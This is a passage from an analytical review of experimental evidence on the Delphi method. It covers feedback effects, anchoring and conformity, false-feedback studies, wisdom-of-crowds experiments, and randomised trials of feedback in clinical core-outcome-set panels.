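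Even so, among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. This is the best sign in the series that students used their own knowledge as well as the group feedback. It is not conclusive, because the comparison pools many questions, and students far from the truth are often answering hard ones, on which everyone may feel unsure and be readier to change their answers. Some of what Dalkey called the pull of the true answer could be doubt about the question.

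The students who kept their answers also tended to be more accurate in round one than those who changed, as his model of holdouts requires. But movement toward the group's average cannot explain all of the improvement, because the whole group's average was more accurate than the holdouts' average in 94 cases before feedback and 125 after.

Dalkey wondered whether showing students the group's median tempted them too much to copy it. He proposed telling each student only where their answer ranked in the group, for example higher than 80% of the others, so that they would have no number to copy. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried this and found that the students' revisions were no better than with the usual median and quartiles.

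### Reasons, facts and ranges

The RAND experiments gave little support to the view, held by many practitioners, that most of Delphi's benefit comes from panelists sharing their reasons. When RAND compared questionnaires with discussion, the questionnaire groups were most accurate in round two and became less accurate in the later rounds, when they also saw each other's reasons.

Dalkey then tested whether sharing reasons improved accuracy. In one group, students whose second answer fell outside the first round's interquartile range wrote down their reasons, and the facilitators gave the group a summary before round three. A control group saw only statistics. The group that saw reasons was no more accurate than the control group and did not improve more. Dalkey stated this "unequivocally", which is fair for those two groups, but an experiment of this size could have detected only a large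 benefit. The students had also probably drawn on much the same general knowledge when they wrote their reasons.

Feedback that included facts worked better. When Dalkey and colleagues added one relevant fact to the median and quartiles, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount and students changed more of their answers. Dalkey had suspected this in 1969, when he wrote that "piling opinion on opinion" would quickly bring diminishing returns but that hard information might not. The result fits the theory that revision helps when it spreads knowledge that some panelists lack. However, the facilitators supplied the fact in this experiment, while a real panel benefits in this way only if a member knows something useful, shares it, and is believed.

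The form of the question may matter too. In two experiments, students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. In one, with 30 students, the median improved on 10 questions and got worse on only 1, the best result in the series. The other experiment is harder to interpret. The group that gave ranges improved on 14 questions and got worse on 5, while a control group that gave single numbers improved on 7 and got worse on 1, so the range group had a larger net gain but a worse ratio of improvements to declines. The facilitators also gave the range group the mean as feedback, which happened to be more accurate than the median because the group's members tended to guess low.

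In another experiment, the facilitators told the students the true answer after each question. The students' first answers became more accurate as the session went on, but the group's median showed no clear trend, and the second round no longer improved the median on later questions.

### Spread and confidence as warnings of error

A facilitator usually has no true answer to compare with the median, but wide disagreement in round one is one sign that the median may be far off. Across single questions, the correlation between the spread of the answers and the error of the median was only 0.26. But when Dalkey averaged the error over questions with similar spreads, the average error rose in nearly a straight line as the spread grew.

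The line was also steeper than it would be for 14 students whose answers scattered independently around the truth, which suggests that the students shared some mistakes.

In these experiments, the subgroups of students who were more confident on a question were not generally more accurate than the whole group. RAND had hoped that facilitators could rely on such subgroups, but the slight advantage Dalkey had reported elsewhere did not reappear. The correlation between a student's confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups.

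The whole group's average confidence was more useful, because the median's error tended to be smaller when that average was higher. When two groups rated their confidence on the same 20 questions, their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.81, so the ratings mostly measured how hard a question was.

Low confidence and widely scattered answers predicted error better together than either did alone. When confidence was high and the first answers lay close together, the median was typically off by a factor of about 1.15. When confidence was equally high but the answers were widely scattered, the typical error was a factor of 2.6 or more, and when average confidence was lowest, it was a factor of three or more. These figures come from first-round answers and would mislead a facilitator who applied them to the final round, when feedback has already drawn the answers together. Neither warning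 sign would help much with a question that nearly everyone answers confidently and wrongly.

### Counting wins and losses

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgments. Delphi was more accurate than statistical groups in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than interacting groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

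A count like this mainly tests whether Delphi wins more often than it would by chance. If every study that had a winner were a fair coin toss, Delphi would beat a plain average in 12 or more out of 14 studies less than 1% of the time. It would beat a meeting in five or more out of six about 11% of the time. The evidence that feedback improves on a plain average is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Delphi beats a meeting, although people more often cite the comparison with meetings as the reason to use Delphi.

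Delphi's record against meetings also depends on which studies are counted. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions. That left Delphi with three wins, one loss and two ties. If each method were equally likely to win, Delphi would win at least three of the four untied comparisons almost a third of the time.

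A count of wins doesn't measure how much Delphi helps. Suppose 12 studies each found that Delphi cut the average error by 1% and two found that it doubled it. Delphi would win 12 to 2, but if all the studies had started with the same error, their average error would have risen by about 13%. A count also gives a study of ten students the same weight as one of 300, and it will favour Delphi if researchers are quicker to publish its successes than its failures.

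Even the meaning of a win is open to choice. Häder and Häder (1998), in *Neuere Entwicklungen bei der Delphi-Methode*, a German review of work on the method, describe four tests of success:

- whether the median's error falls between the first round and the last
- whether the true value lies within the range of the final answers
- whether the group does better than its best members
- whether panelists' revisions take them toward the truth or only toward the group's average

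These tests can give opposite results for the same example. For instance, a panel that converges tightly on a slightly better median passes the first test but may fail the second.

Woudenberg's 1991 review was less favourable. According to Häder and Häder, Woudenberg judged Delphi superior in only about half of the tests, considered that too few, and reached a negative conclusion about the method. Graefe and Armstrong read the same review as finding a slight advantage for Delphi over unstructured groups. The two readings are compatible, since Delphi could have won half of the comparisons, lost fewer than half and tied the rest. Rowe and Wright's figures for interacting groups are not so different either. They show Delphi doing better in five of eight studies (63%), compared with three of six in Graefe and Armstrong's count. On meetings at least, the reviewers seem to disagree less about the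 results than about how well a method must perform before it should be recommended.

Häder and Häder thought that Woudenberg should have asked why Delphi failed in the other half. They argued that a tool is not useless just because it fails when people use it for the wrong job. This is reasonable, but it defends the method only if someone can specify in advance which jobs suit it. Otherwise any failure can be blamed on misuse. Häder and Häder found no satisfactory account of when to prefer Delphi to a group discussion, and the experiments were a poor basis for one. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), which accompanied Rowe and Wright's review, noted that validation studies were few and often failed to describe the relevant conditions.

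### Four methods on the same ten questions

Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment provides some of the effect sizes that a count omits. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. Most groups had four to six members, worked for an hour and competed for small cash prizes.

Some groups simply met and agreed on answers. The nominal groups followed the estimate-talk-estimate procedure, and the median of their final private estimates became the group's answer. Members of the Delphi groups worked on separate computers for two rounds. Between rounds, they saw every member's estimate, confidence interval and comments, as well as the mean, median and standard deviation. The remaining groups used a prediction market, where they traded contracts whose value depended on the right answer. The last price served as the group's estimate.

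All the groups answered the same ten questions, and the answer to each was a percentage. For one question, the students were given the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 1900, which was 4.1%, and had to estimate the share in 2000. Before running the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong asked specialists to predict the outcome. Eight replied, and none expected the meetings to do better than any structured method.

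Delphi had the lowest average error, 5.62 percentage points, followed by nominal groups at 5.92, prediction markets at 7.07 and meetings at 7.21. None of these overall differences was statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two questions and never significantly less accurate, while prediction markets were less accurate than meetings on three. With only 11 groups for each method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of about one point.

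The Delphi result was 3.60 points closer to the truth than a typical student's first estimate, but only 0.54 points closer than the average of those first estimates. Averaging alone, which needs no feedback, accounts for about 85% of the gain. The remaining 0.54-point gain was statistically significant, but the corresponding gains for nominal groups (0.41) and markets (0.17) were not.

Feedback may not account for even the full half point. Graefe and Armstrong took the mean of the first estimates but the median of the final ones, and switching from the mean to the median could have produced part of the difference.

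Results on individual questions varied more in the nominal groups, whose members talked to each other, than in the Delphi groups. Compared with the average of their first estimates, the nominal groups gained 8.8 points on a question about motor vehicle production and lost 5.0 on one about households with computers. The largest gain for Delphi was 3.6 points and the largest loss was 2.1. Discussion may allow one member to move a group a long way, whether that member is well or badly informed. This would explain why researchers have not found either procedure to be consistently more accurate. Graefe and Armstrong cite one earlier experiment in which nominal groups were more accurate than Delphi groups and two that found no difference.

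They also asked the students how the work had gone. The Delphi groups reported the most disagreement among members and yet the most confidence in the group's answers. The students who had met face to face reported good cooperation but had the least confidence in the result.

### Do students have anything to tell one another?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the panelists' knowledge was too similar. Häder and Häder argue that students in one seminar begin with much the same knowledge about, for example, the price of apples in an American state. Feedback then gives them no new information, so the experiment cannot show what Delphi does for a panel whose members know different things. Graefe and Armstrong make a similar point about their own questions, which they contrast with choosing a site for a shop, where one expert may know about labour costs, another about traffic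 and another about the people who live nearby.

The objection explains why the gains were small, but students with nothing at all to tell each other should not have improved, and Dalkey's did. They probably learned from the numbers alone, because a student who had no idea of the answer could borrow from those who had some idea. Accuracy also increased when a single fact was added, which supports the idea that the method helps more when there is something new to pass on.

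Studies that used forecasts or better-informed people bear on the objection more directly. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of Rowe and Wright's review, reports that expert panels tended to gain more from Delphi than novice groups did. Häder and Häder describe an experiment by Brockhoff in which discussion groups did better than Delphi on almanac questions. They also describe another study in which Delphi gave better short-term forecasts than group questioning.

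In a study by Riggs, students predicted the results of two football games four weeks ahead. The press had covered one game heavily and the other hardly at all, and the Delphi groups predicted both results more accurately than the discussion groups. With only two games, though, groups that guessed well by chance would look skilful.

Feedback looks less useful in tests outside the classroom. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, established work groups made four real sales forecasts using Delphi or one of three other procedures. Every procedure was more accurate than the average of the members' own earlier forecasts. The first round of Delphi produced one of the greatest improvements. If this was the round before any feedback, as the first round usually is, the exchange between members cannot have caused the improvement. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*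 reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which markets, whose traders see a price but no reasons, performed as well as Delphi.

Rowe and Wright gave theoretical and empirical grounds for thinking that a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better than the typical laboratory version. But laboratory results do not necessarily understate what experts would achieve, because experts can bring new problems as well as new knowledge. Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that pressures toward consensus remain even when panelists are anonymous. For example, a panelist's stated confidence may signal status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. Confidence was only unevenly related to accuracy among Dalkey's students, and the relationship could well be weaker among professionals with reputations to protect.

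These difficulties have led researchers to spend less effort on ranking whole methods and more on studying what makes individual panelists revise their judgments. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996) criticised earlier attempts to validate the techniques themselves and called for a new direction. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* examined the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority opinions have some protection. Most student panels are not varied enough, even if anonymity gives minority opinions some protection.

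In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) took this approach further. They defined virtuous opinion change as a revision that brings a person closer to the right answer. Each participant gave an opinion, received information such as other people's opinions, and could then revise. Because this design does not require a real interacting group, the researchers could control what each participant saw and test more people.

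One forecasting experiment varied the size of the groups and the diversity of their opinions. Participants were more likely to change their forecasts in the smallest and largest groups than in medium-sized ones. But the amount by which their accuracy improved did not depend on group size, so a facilitator who counted revisions would have wrongly concluded that some group sizes worked better than others.

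## Experiments on anchoring and conformity

Panelists who revise toward the group's answer may have learned something from it, or they may be anchoring on the number or conforming to the crowd. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two kinds of social influence in its discussion of how popular choices become more popular. Informational influence occurs when people believe that others know more than they do. Normative influence, which produces conformity, occurs when people feel uncomfortable acting against the crowd.

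Anchoring is a separate cause that doesn't require a group. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants before asking them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The participants saw the number come from the wheel, so they could hardly have mistaken it for anyone's opinion. Even so, the median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

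The three causes lead to different predictions.

| Why panelists move | If the feedback is false | If they see no reasons | If their answers are anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the number | They move toward it, even if they know it is irrelevant | They move just as far | They move just as far |
| Treating answers as evidence | They move unless they know enough to doubt it, and return when they see honest figures | They move only as far as they trust the group | They still move, but cannot give experts more weight |
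| Wishing to fit in | They move toward the false majority, even if they privately think it wrong | They move just as far | They move less |

All three causes would lead panelists to follow false feedback on a question they know little about. Following it isn't irrational, since panelists normally have good reason to trust the facilitator. To tell the causes apart, an experimenter has to vary something else, such as whether the question has a factual answer or whether panelists later receive honest feedback.

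### False feedback in Delphi panels

In *The Delphi Technique*, Cyphert and Gant (1971) describe planting a false result in a real Delphi study on the goals of the University of Virginia's school of education. The panel had rated one item below average, but the facilitators reported a high rating, and the panel then rated the item above average. Cyphert and Gant concluded that a facilitator could use the method to mould opinion as well as to collect it.

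Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer also gave their panelists false feedback, then returned to accurate feedback and kept collecting answers. The 21 panelists, members of a transportation planning class, rated the importance of nine planning goals on a nine-point scale over four rounds. After each round, they saw a chart of the group's ratings and the mean. For the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low, the experimenters falsified the first chart so that the group seemed to care much less about costs than it did. They chose this goal because the class had largely agreed on it and because they expected the false chart to greatly surprise most participants.

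In round two, some participants lowered their ratings toward the false mean. The distribution changed by 38%, so at least eight of the 21 participants changed their ratings. On the other eight goals, where the feedback was accurate, the change averaged about 17%, or three to four people. Some ratings would have changed anyway, since in a typical round about 15% of participants whose rating already matched the most common one also changed it.

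By round three, the ratings had nearly returned to where they started. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that when participants saw the true round-two ratings, which were higher than the false ones, they thought the group was moving toward their original view and felt free to go back to it. If so, the panel recovered because the facilitators resumed honest feedback. A panel could not recover this way if the facilitator falsified the feedback in every round or made the same innocent mistake in every summary.

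The mean rating for the cost goal also did not quite recover. It was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the last. The difference is small, and honest feedback moved some other goals further, but this was the only one of the nine goals whose mean fell. Anchoring would predict a lasting effect like this. The quick return fits the other two explanations better, because participants who had treated the chart as evidence would disregard it once they saw new figures, and participants who had followed it to fit in would no longer have a reason to.

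A questionnaire at the end gives some support to the second of these. Participants whose final judgments were close to the majority's were less satisfied with the process and found it harder to exchange ideas through the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues could not tell whether conforming had caused the dissatisfaction or resulted from it. They worried that some participants had conformed only in their answers and would later return to their original views. A programme based on the panel's consensus would then disappoint people who had appeared to agree to it.

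Questions about values also help separate the effect of evidence from that of conformity, because they have no factual answer that the median could indicate. In Mulgrave and Ducanis's study of dogmatism, published in the same 1975 handbook, 98 graduate students answered almanac questions and also said what American values ought to be. When their almanac answers fell outside the interquartile range, the most dogmatic quarter or so of the class changed them 76% of the time, and the least dogmatic quarter or so changed them 63% of the time. For answers about what values ought to be, the figures were almost as high, at 72% and 59%. When answers about values fell inside the range, the two groups changed them only 13% and 7% of the time.

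If the students had moved mainly because they thought others knew more, they should have moved much less on questions where nobody could look up the answer. Some may have treated their classmates' moral opinions as evidence. Others may have carelessly given an extreme answer and corrected it on a second look, and a comparison group without feedback would have shown whether this happened. Even so, the result is one of the better signs that anonymous panelists care where the majority stands.

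### Less spread without more accuracy

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment designed to give participants no reason to conform. The participants were 144 students at ETH Zurich, who took part in groups of 12. They sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions on Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders were registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers and nothing for agreeing with the group.

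In each session, the students answered two questions with no feedback, two after seeing the mean of the group's last answers, and two after seeing everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. Each condition therefore produced 24 sets of group answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale because a few answers were far too high. For example, the true number of murders was 198, but the arithmetic mean of the first answers was 838. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 174.

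Feedback greatly reduced the spread of the answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's geometric mean. Without feedback, neither changed much. Feedback also made the students more confident in their own answers than repeated answering alone did.

Lorenz and colleagues also measured how well a group's answers surrounded the truth. They counted the answers on each side of it and took the smaller count, so a group of 12 scored six if the answers were split evenly and zero if all were too high or all were too low. Feedback lowered this score by about one point. This matters to a client who assumes the truth lies within the panel's range. But the score can be badly misleading as a measure of accuracy. If all 12 students had put the number of murders at 199, they would have scored zero despite missing by only one.

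The lack of a significant gain in accuracy doesn't prove there was none, and the group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a coincidence. The geometric mean of the first answers was too low on all six questions, while the arithmetic mean that students saw was usually far too high, so students who moved toward it tended to approach the truth from below. This is close to an accidental false-feedback experiment, since the students improved by following a figure that was often much less accurate than their own. For Swiss population density, the mean of all first answers was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the true figure is 184.

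### The dispute over Lorenz's results

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, analysed the same data and focused on the individual students. Exchanging information improved their estimates, so they earned more money. On this reading, their greater confidence was appropriate.

In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) agreed that individuals had improved but pointed out that the error identity made this inevitable, because the spread of the answers had fallen while the group's error had stayed about the same. They also noted that the payments could not have caused the students' confidence, because students rated their confidence before learning what they had earned. They were more concerned about an outsider who consults such a group, sees varied opinions and high confidence, and concludes that the truth must lie somewhere in between.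 That would be reasonable for the first round's answers but may not be for the fifth's, and the outsider could easily miss the difference, because opinions tend to stay varied even after people have influenced each other. Rauhut and colleagues called it "collective tunnel vision" when a group's range has narrowed and its confidence has grown while the truth has ended up near the edge of that range.

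The two sides mostly agree about the data and differ about whose accuracy matters. Farrell's point is a good one for the students themselves, since people whose answers have moved closer to the truth, on average, have some right to feel surer of them, even without having seen the result. Rauhut's reply about the timing of the payments doesn't change this. But a Delphi client usually receives only the panel's final answer and its spread. Rauhut's warning is the important one for that reader, because panelists who have seen each other's numbers don't confirm the answer independently, however confident they are.

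*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which people in groups of six estimated proportions in three rounds and saw each other's answers between rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third, so nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange.

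### Who sees whose answers

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the effect depends on who sees whose answers. They randomly assigned 1,360 people to online groups of 40, which worked on tasks such as estimating the number of gumballs in a jar. In the decentralised groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer. In the centralised groups, one person was connected to all the rest, who saw only that person's answer. Control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, so the experimenters could rule out improvement from reconsidering alone.

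The decentralised groups' average answer became more accurate. The centralised groups were as likely to get worse as to get better, depending on whether the person at the centre was right. People with larger errors revised more, so the decentralised groups moved toward their more accurate members.

These results seem to contradict Lorenz's, particularly because the Zurich groups were also decentralised. Every student who received feedback saw either all the other answers or a mean that counted them equally. But the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data by Madirolas and de Polavieja, who found that students closer to the truth had revised less there too. The mechanism behind Becker's gains was therefore present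 in Lorenz's groups, whose error did fall a little. With 24 sets of answers per condition, a real but modest gain could easily fail a significance test.

A decentralised exchange isn't always better, however. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four sets of experimental data from 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. This may be because a few huge answers can pull the mean far above the truth. In Lorenz's data, they left the arithmetic mean of the first answers closer to the truth than an individual student's answer in only 21.3% of cases. On questions like these, a group would often do better to follow a random member than its own mean. Facilitators can largely avoid this problem by reporting the median.

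### When the first answer comes before the others

In a standard Delphi, everyone answers before anyone sees feedback. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021) studied what happens without this safeguard. In eight laboratory sessions, participants took turns choosing between two answers to questions on art, geometry, history and other subjects. In one condition they could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and in the other they chose independently.

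On the 25 questions that most people got right on their own, the independent groups produced a correct majority 179 times out of 200 over the eight sessions, and the groups that could see earlier votes did so 160 times. The independent groups did better in seven sessions and tied in one. If the two conditions were equally good, all seven untied sessions would favour the same condition less than 2% of the time.

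Individuals nevertheless became more accurate when they could see earlier votes. A hypothetical example shows how individual accuracy can rise while correct majorities become less common. Suppose 65% of people would answer each of ten questions correctly on their own, giving a correct majority on all ten. If people saw and followed earlier votes, the share answering correctly might rise to 95% on eight questions but fall to 10% on the other two. Average individual accuracy would then rise from 65% to 78%, but the number of correct majorities would fall from ten to eight.

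Frey and van de Rijt's model shows when such a mistake can last. With a fixed, fairly strong level of influence and a long line of voters, a question that 30% of people would get wrong on their own has only one stable outcome, in which about 98% are right. If 40% would get it wrong, there is a second stable outcome in which only 19% are right, and a few early mistakes can send the group there. An online experiment with groups of 100 gave similar results. Later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones, according to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, an early wrong majority was still in place after all 100 had voted.

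The effect reversed on questions that most people got wrong independently. In groups of 100, independent voters reached a correct majority on only 9% of these questions, compared with 30% for voters who could see earlier votes. A large independent group is almost certain to be wrong on such a question, so a chance run of correct early votes can only help. Groups of 15 did not benefit from seeing earlier votes on these questions.

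Participants gave more weight to the running count when more people had voted. Raising the share of correct earlier votes from 40% to 60% multiplied a typical participant's odds of answering correctly by about 1.6 among the first 50 voters in a large group and by about 2.1 among the second 50. Because later votes were partly copies of earlier ones, they justified less extra weight than independent votes would have. Participants still followed earlier votes when their reward depended only on their own answers, but less than under a mixed scheme.

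The same imbalance affects numerical estimates. Suppose ten panelists answer in turn, and each one after the first moves halfway from their own estimate to the average of the answers already given. The first panelist's estimate has a weight of 35% in the final average, the second's 12% and the last one's 5%. If all the panelists had answered before moving halfway toward their common average, each original estimate would have a weight of 10%.

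A real-time Delphi that shows panelists the current median before they answer therefore works more like Frey and van de Rijt's voting line than like a classic Delphi, and it may be most vulnerable when only a few people have answered. In a classic Delphi, no panelist gains extra influence by answering early, though the first median may still be far from the truth.

### Giving too much weight to one's own answer

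Research on advice has repeatedly found that people revise their judgments too little, in contrast to the excessive readiness to move discussed so far. In three studies reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people for an estimate, showed them an adviser's estimate, and asked for a final one. People gave the advice less weight than their own opinion. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. A common explanation for this discounting is that people know the reasons for their own answer but see only a number from the adviser.

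Panelists who give too much weight to their own answers lose more accuracy when the advice combines more people's judgments. Suppose everyone's errors are independent and have a typical size of 100, and a panelist keeps 70% of the weight on their own answer. With one adviser, the panelist's typical error falls to 76, not much worse than the 71 they would get by weighting both answers equally. If the advice is the average of eleven other panelists' answers, keeping 70% still leaves an error of 71, but the best weighting would reduce it to 29. That weighting gives the panelist's own answer only a twelfth of the total, which most people would find hard to accept. Errors that the whole panel shares would narrow the gap, because they would make the average less reliable.

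This harms individual panelists and any client who consults one of them instead of the whole panel. The panel's average gets worse mainly when the most stubborn members are also the least accurate.

Panelists can overweight their own answers or follow the group too readily, and a panel can easily have both faults. Some panelists may follow the group while others ignore it. A single panelist can also make both errors through one habit, such as always moving 30% of the way to the median. That is too little if the median rests on eleven independent and competent estimates, but too much if the facilitator invented it, because the panelist should then not move at all. The participants in Scheibe's study could not tell whether the chart they saw was genuine. If it had been, the same movement might have been too small.

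Panelists' habit of favoring their own earlier answers also affects how to interpret later rounds. A panelist who keeps 70% of the weight on their last answer each time, and sees roughly the same median four times, ends up with only 24% of the weight on their first answer. When panelists see only numbers, continued convergence can be a sign of double counting, as DeGroot's model suggests, but some of it may be a slow correction by people who moved too little at the start. An observer can't tell the two apart from the final spread.

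### How much anonymity prevents

Supporters of the Delphi method have long argued that anonymity protects panelists from social pressure. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (O'Brien, 1978) reviewed the evidence for the claim that the method "reduces or eliminates" social and psychological effects. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that it reduces these effects than that it eliminates them.

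The best-known experiments on conformity began with people in the same room. As Becker recounts, Solomon Asch (1951) found that participants would give an obviously false answer when everyone else had disagreed with their initial belief. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A study of normative and informational social influences upon individual judgment*, repeated Asch's task with participants in separate booths who answered by pressing buttons. Anonymity reduced the number of errors that agreed with the false majority, but participants still made many. They were comparing the lengths of lines, so they had little need for anyone else's knowledge.

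The Zurich students were also anonymous and were paid only for accuracy, yet their answers converged strongly. They had nothing to gain by agreeing, so most of the convergence probably came from anchoring or from a reasonable use of other people's answers. But their first answers, given before any feedback, already seemed closer together in the conditions where others would see them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the students may have felt uneasy about sharing an estimate far from everyone else's. The difference came mainly from the crime questions, and with so few groups it could be due to chance.

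Anonymity may make it easier to give in. The method's founders wanted panelists to be able to change their minds without embarrassment, but anonymity also lets panelists change their answers without changing their minds. Someone who suddenly drops a strong position in a meeting can expect questions from colleagues, while in a Delphi the other panelists don't notice. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer suggested that anonymity had perhaps encouraged their participants to give in on paper.

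Anonymity removes the influence of particular people, but it doesn't prevent anchoring, because the questionnaire shows the same median with or without names. Anonymity also doesn't hide which view the majority holds.

### Remedies

The remedy with the best experimental support is to record a private answer from each panelist before showing any feedback. Frey and van de Rijt contrast their results with earlier experiments in which group decisions improved after people voted independently, saw the others' votes, and could then revise. Deutsch and Gerard found that participants who wrote down their own judgment before learning the others' were much less likely to follow a false majority. Recording private answers first protects less on questions that most people get wrong, because the first independent majority is already mistaken.

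Recording the first answers also lets the facilitator return to them later. Minson and Mueller studied pairs who made a joint estimate without first committing to individual ones, which they describe as common practice in real settings. They argue that such an estimate doesn't combine two independent inputs, because people who interact come to share perspectives. If the discussion misleads the pair, nobody can recover what each person would have said alone.

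The drawback is that a panelist who has committed to an answer may defend it. Deutsch and Gerard's participants were right to resist because the majority was wrong, but the same commitment could strengthen the tendency Yaniv and Kleinberger found.

Another remedy is to show panelists the reasons before the numbers. In principle, this delays anchoring and lets them judge an argument before they know how popular its conclusion is. Scheibe and colleagues had some grounds for recommending fuller reasons. Their feedback consisted mostly of charts, because the falsified chart came with no written comments and the speed of the exercise discouraged participants from writing many later. They thought this "hard" feedback could force an irrational and perhaps temporary consensus. Their experiment shows that charts alone can mislead, but it doesn't show whether reading reasons first would help, because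 they didn't run a second group that did so.

The evidence on exchanging reasons is mixed. Becker's dissertation describes an experiment by Gustafson and colleagues (1973) in which written feedback did not improve on independent estimates, but discussion improved on them significantly. Becker suggests that the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from written feedback, since later studies found one. Discussion lets people explain themselves, but it also removes their anonymity and lets a confident speaker dominate, so a gain from discussion doesn't show how exchanging written reasons would affect a Delphi.

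Balanced arguments are meant to solve a different problem, which arises when a facilitator passes on reasons in proportion to their popularity. The majority's case is then longer and seems stronger, even if it rests on a single fact that ten people have repeated. Giving each side similar space stops panelists from counting arguments as votes, but it can also make a weak position look credible, especially when one side has little evidence. Lorenz, Becker, and Frey and van de Rijt all used feedback without reasons, so their experiments cannot show which of these effects is larger.

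Changing how the numbers appear is easier, and Lorenz's experiment gives some reason to show every answer instead of only the mean. The truth moved further toward the edge of the group's range when students saw only the mean. A full list shows that people disagree and gives them no single number to move toward. It also protects against sabotage. A few of Lorenz's students entered absurdly large numbers for fun, apparently to see how far they could move the mean, and a reader who sees every answer can ignore such an entry.

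Dalkey, Brown and Cochran withheld the median and told students only where they ranked, but this did not make revisions more accurate. That result would be expected if anchoring on the median does harm on some questions while the information it provides helps on others. A facilitator who hides the median to prevent anchoring also hides it from the panelists who most need to learn that their estimates are far from everyone else's.

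## Randomised trials of feedback in working panels

Most of the experiments described so far used students or paid volunteers, who had little stake in what their group decided. Some researchers have instead run randomised trials inside Delphi studies that were going ahead anyway. They assign panelists at random to two or more groups, called arms, and give each arm different feedback. The arms should start with similar mixes of opinion, so if their later ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the feedback is the likely cause.

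Many of these panels are choosing a core outcome set, a short list of results that every trial of treatments for a condition should measure. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the need for such lists with a survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials, in which researchers had used 2,194 different measurement scales. Patients and health professionals usually rate a long list of outcomes from 1 to 9, see feedback, and rate them again. The facilitator keeps the items that enough panelists rate 7 or higher, and the final set is then decided at a meeting.

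These trials can't test accuracy, because questions such as which outcomes matter most after bowel surgery have no reference answer. They can measure how much panelists change their judgments, how closely they agree and which items they keep. The sample size depends on how many people the host study recruits, and is often too small to detect modest effects.

### Whose opinions panelists see

Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, worked with panels on colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. The first two were choosing outcomes for research, and the third was choosing what surgeons should tell patients before an operation. In round two, all panelists saw their own earlier ratings. One arm also saw a summary of ratings from their own group, either patients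 or professionals, while the other arm saw separate summaries for both groups.

The type of feedback made almost no difference to how often panelists changed their ratings or by how much. Panelists in both arms changed about half their ratings, except the oesophageal professionals, who changed more than three quarters. But patients and professionals agreed more often on which items to keep or drop when they had seen each other's ratings.

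| Panel | Patients and professionals in round two | Items agreed on after seeing own group only | Items agreed on after seeing both groups | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 86 and 78 | 30 of 46 | 34 of 46 | 9 |
| Breast reconstruction | 190 and 69 | 28 of 34 | 32 of 34 | 12 |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 145 and 107 | 19 of 29 | 40 of 51 | 13 |

The gains are similar, but each amounts to only a few items. In the colorectal panel, patients and professionals both kept ten items whichever feedback they saw, and all the extra agreement was about which items to drop. The two arms of the oesophageal panel aren't directly comparable because they rated different sets of items. Panelists who saw only their own group's ratings also rated only the items that group had kept after round one, which left 29 that both patients and professionals rated. The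 other arm rated all 51, including many that one group had already rejected, which were probably easier to agree to drop.

On the 29 items that everyone rated, the average gap between patients and professionals was 0.23 points in the arm that saw feedback from both groups and 0.40 in the other arm. This is better evidence that the feedback brought the two groups' ratings closer. Brookes and colleagues also found that, in all three panels, the spread of ratings fell more in the arm that saw feedback from both groups. In the colorectal panel, however, that arm began with a wider spread. Its average standard deviation fell from 2.25 to 1.73, while the other arm's fell from 2.07 to 1.73.

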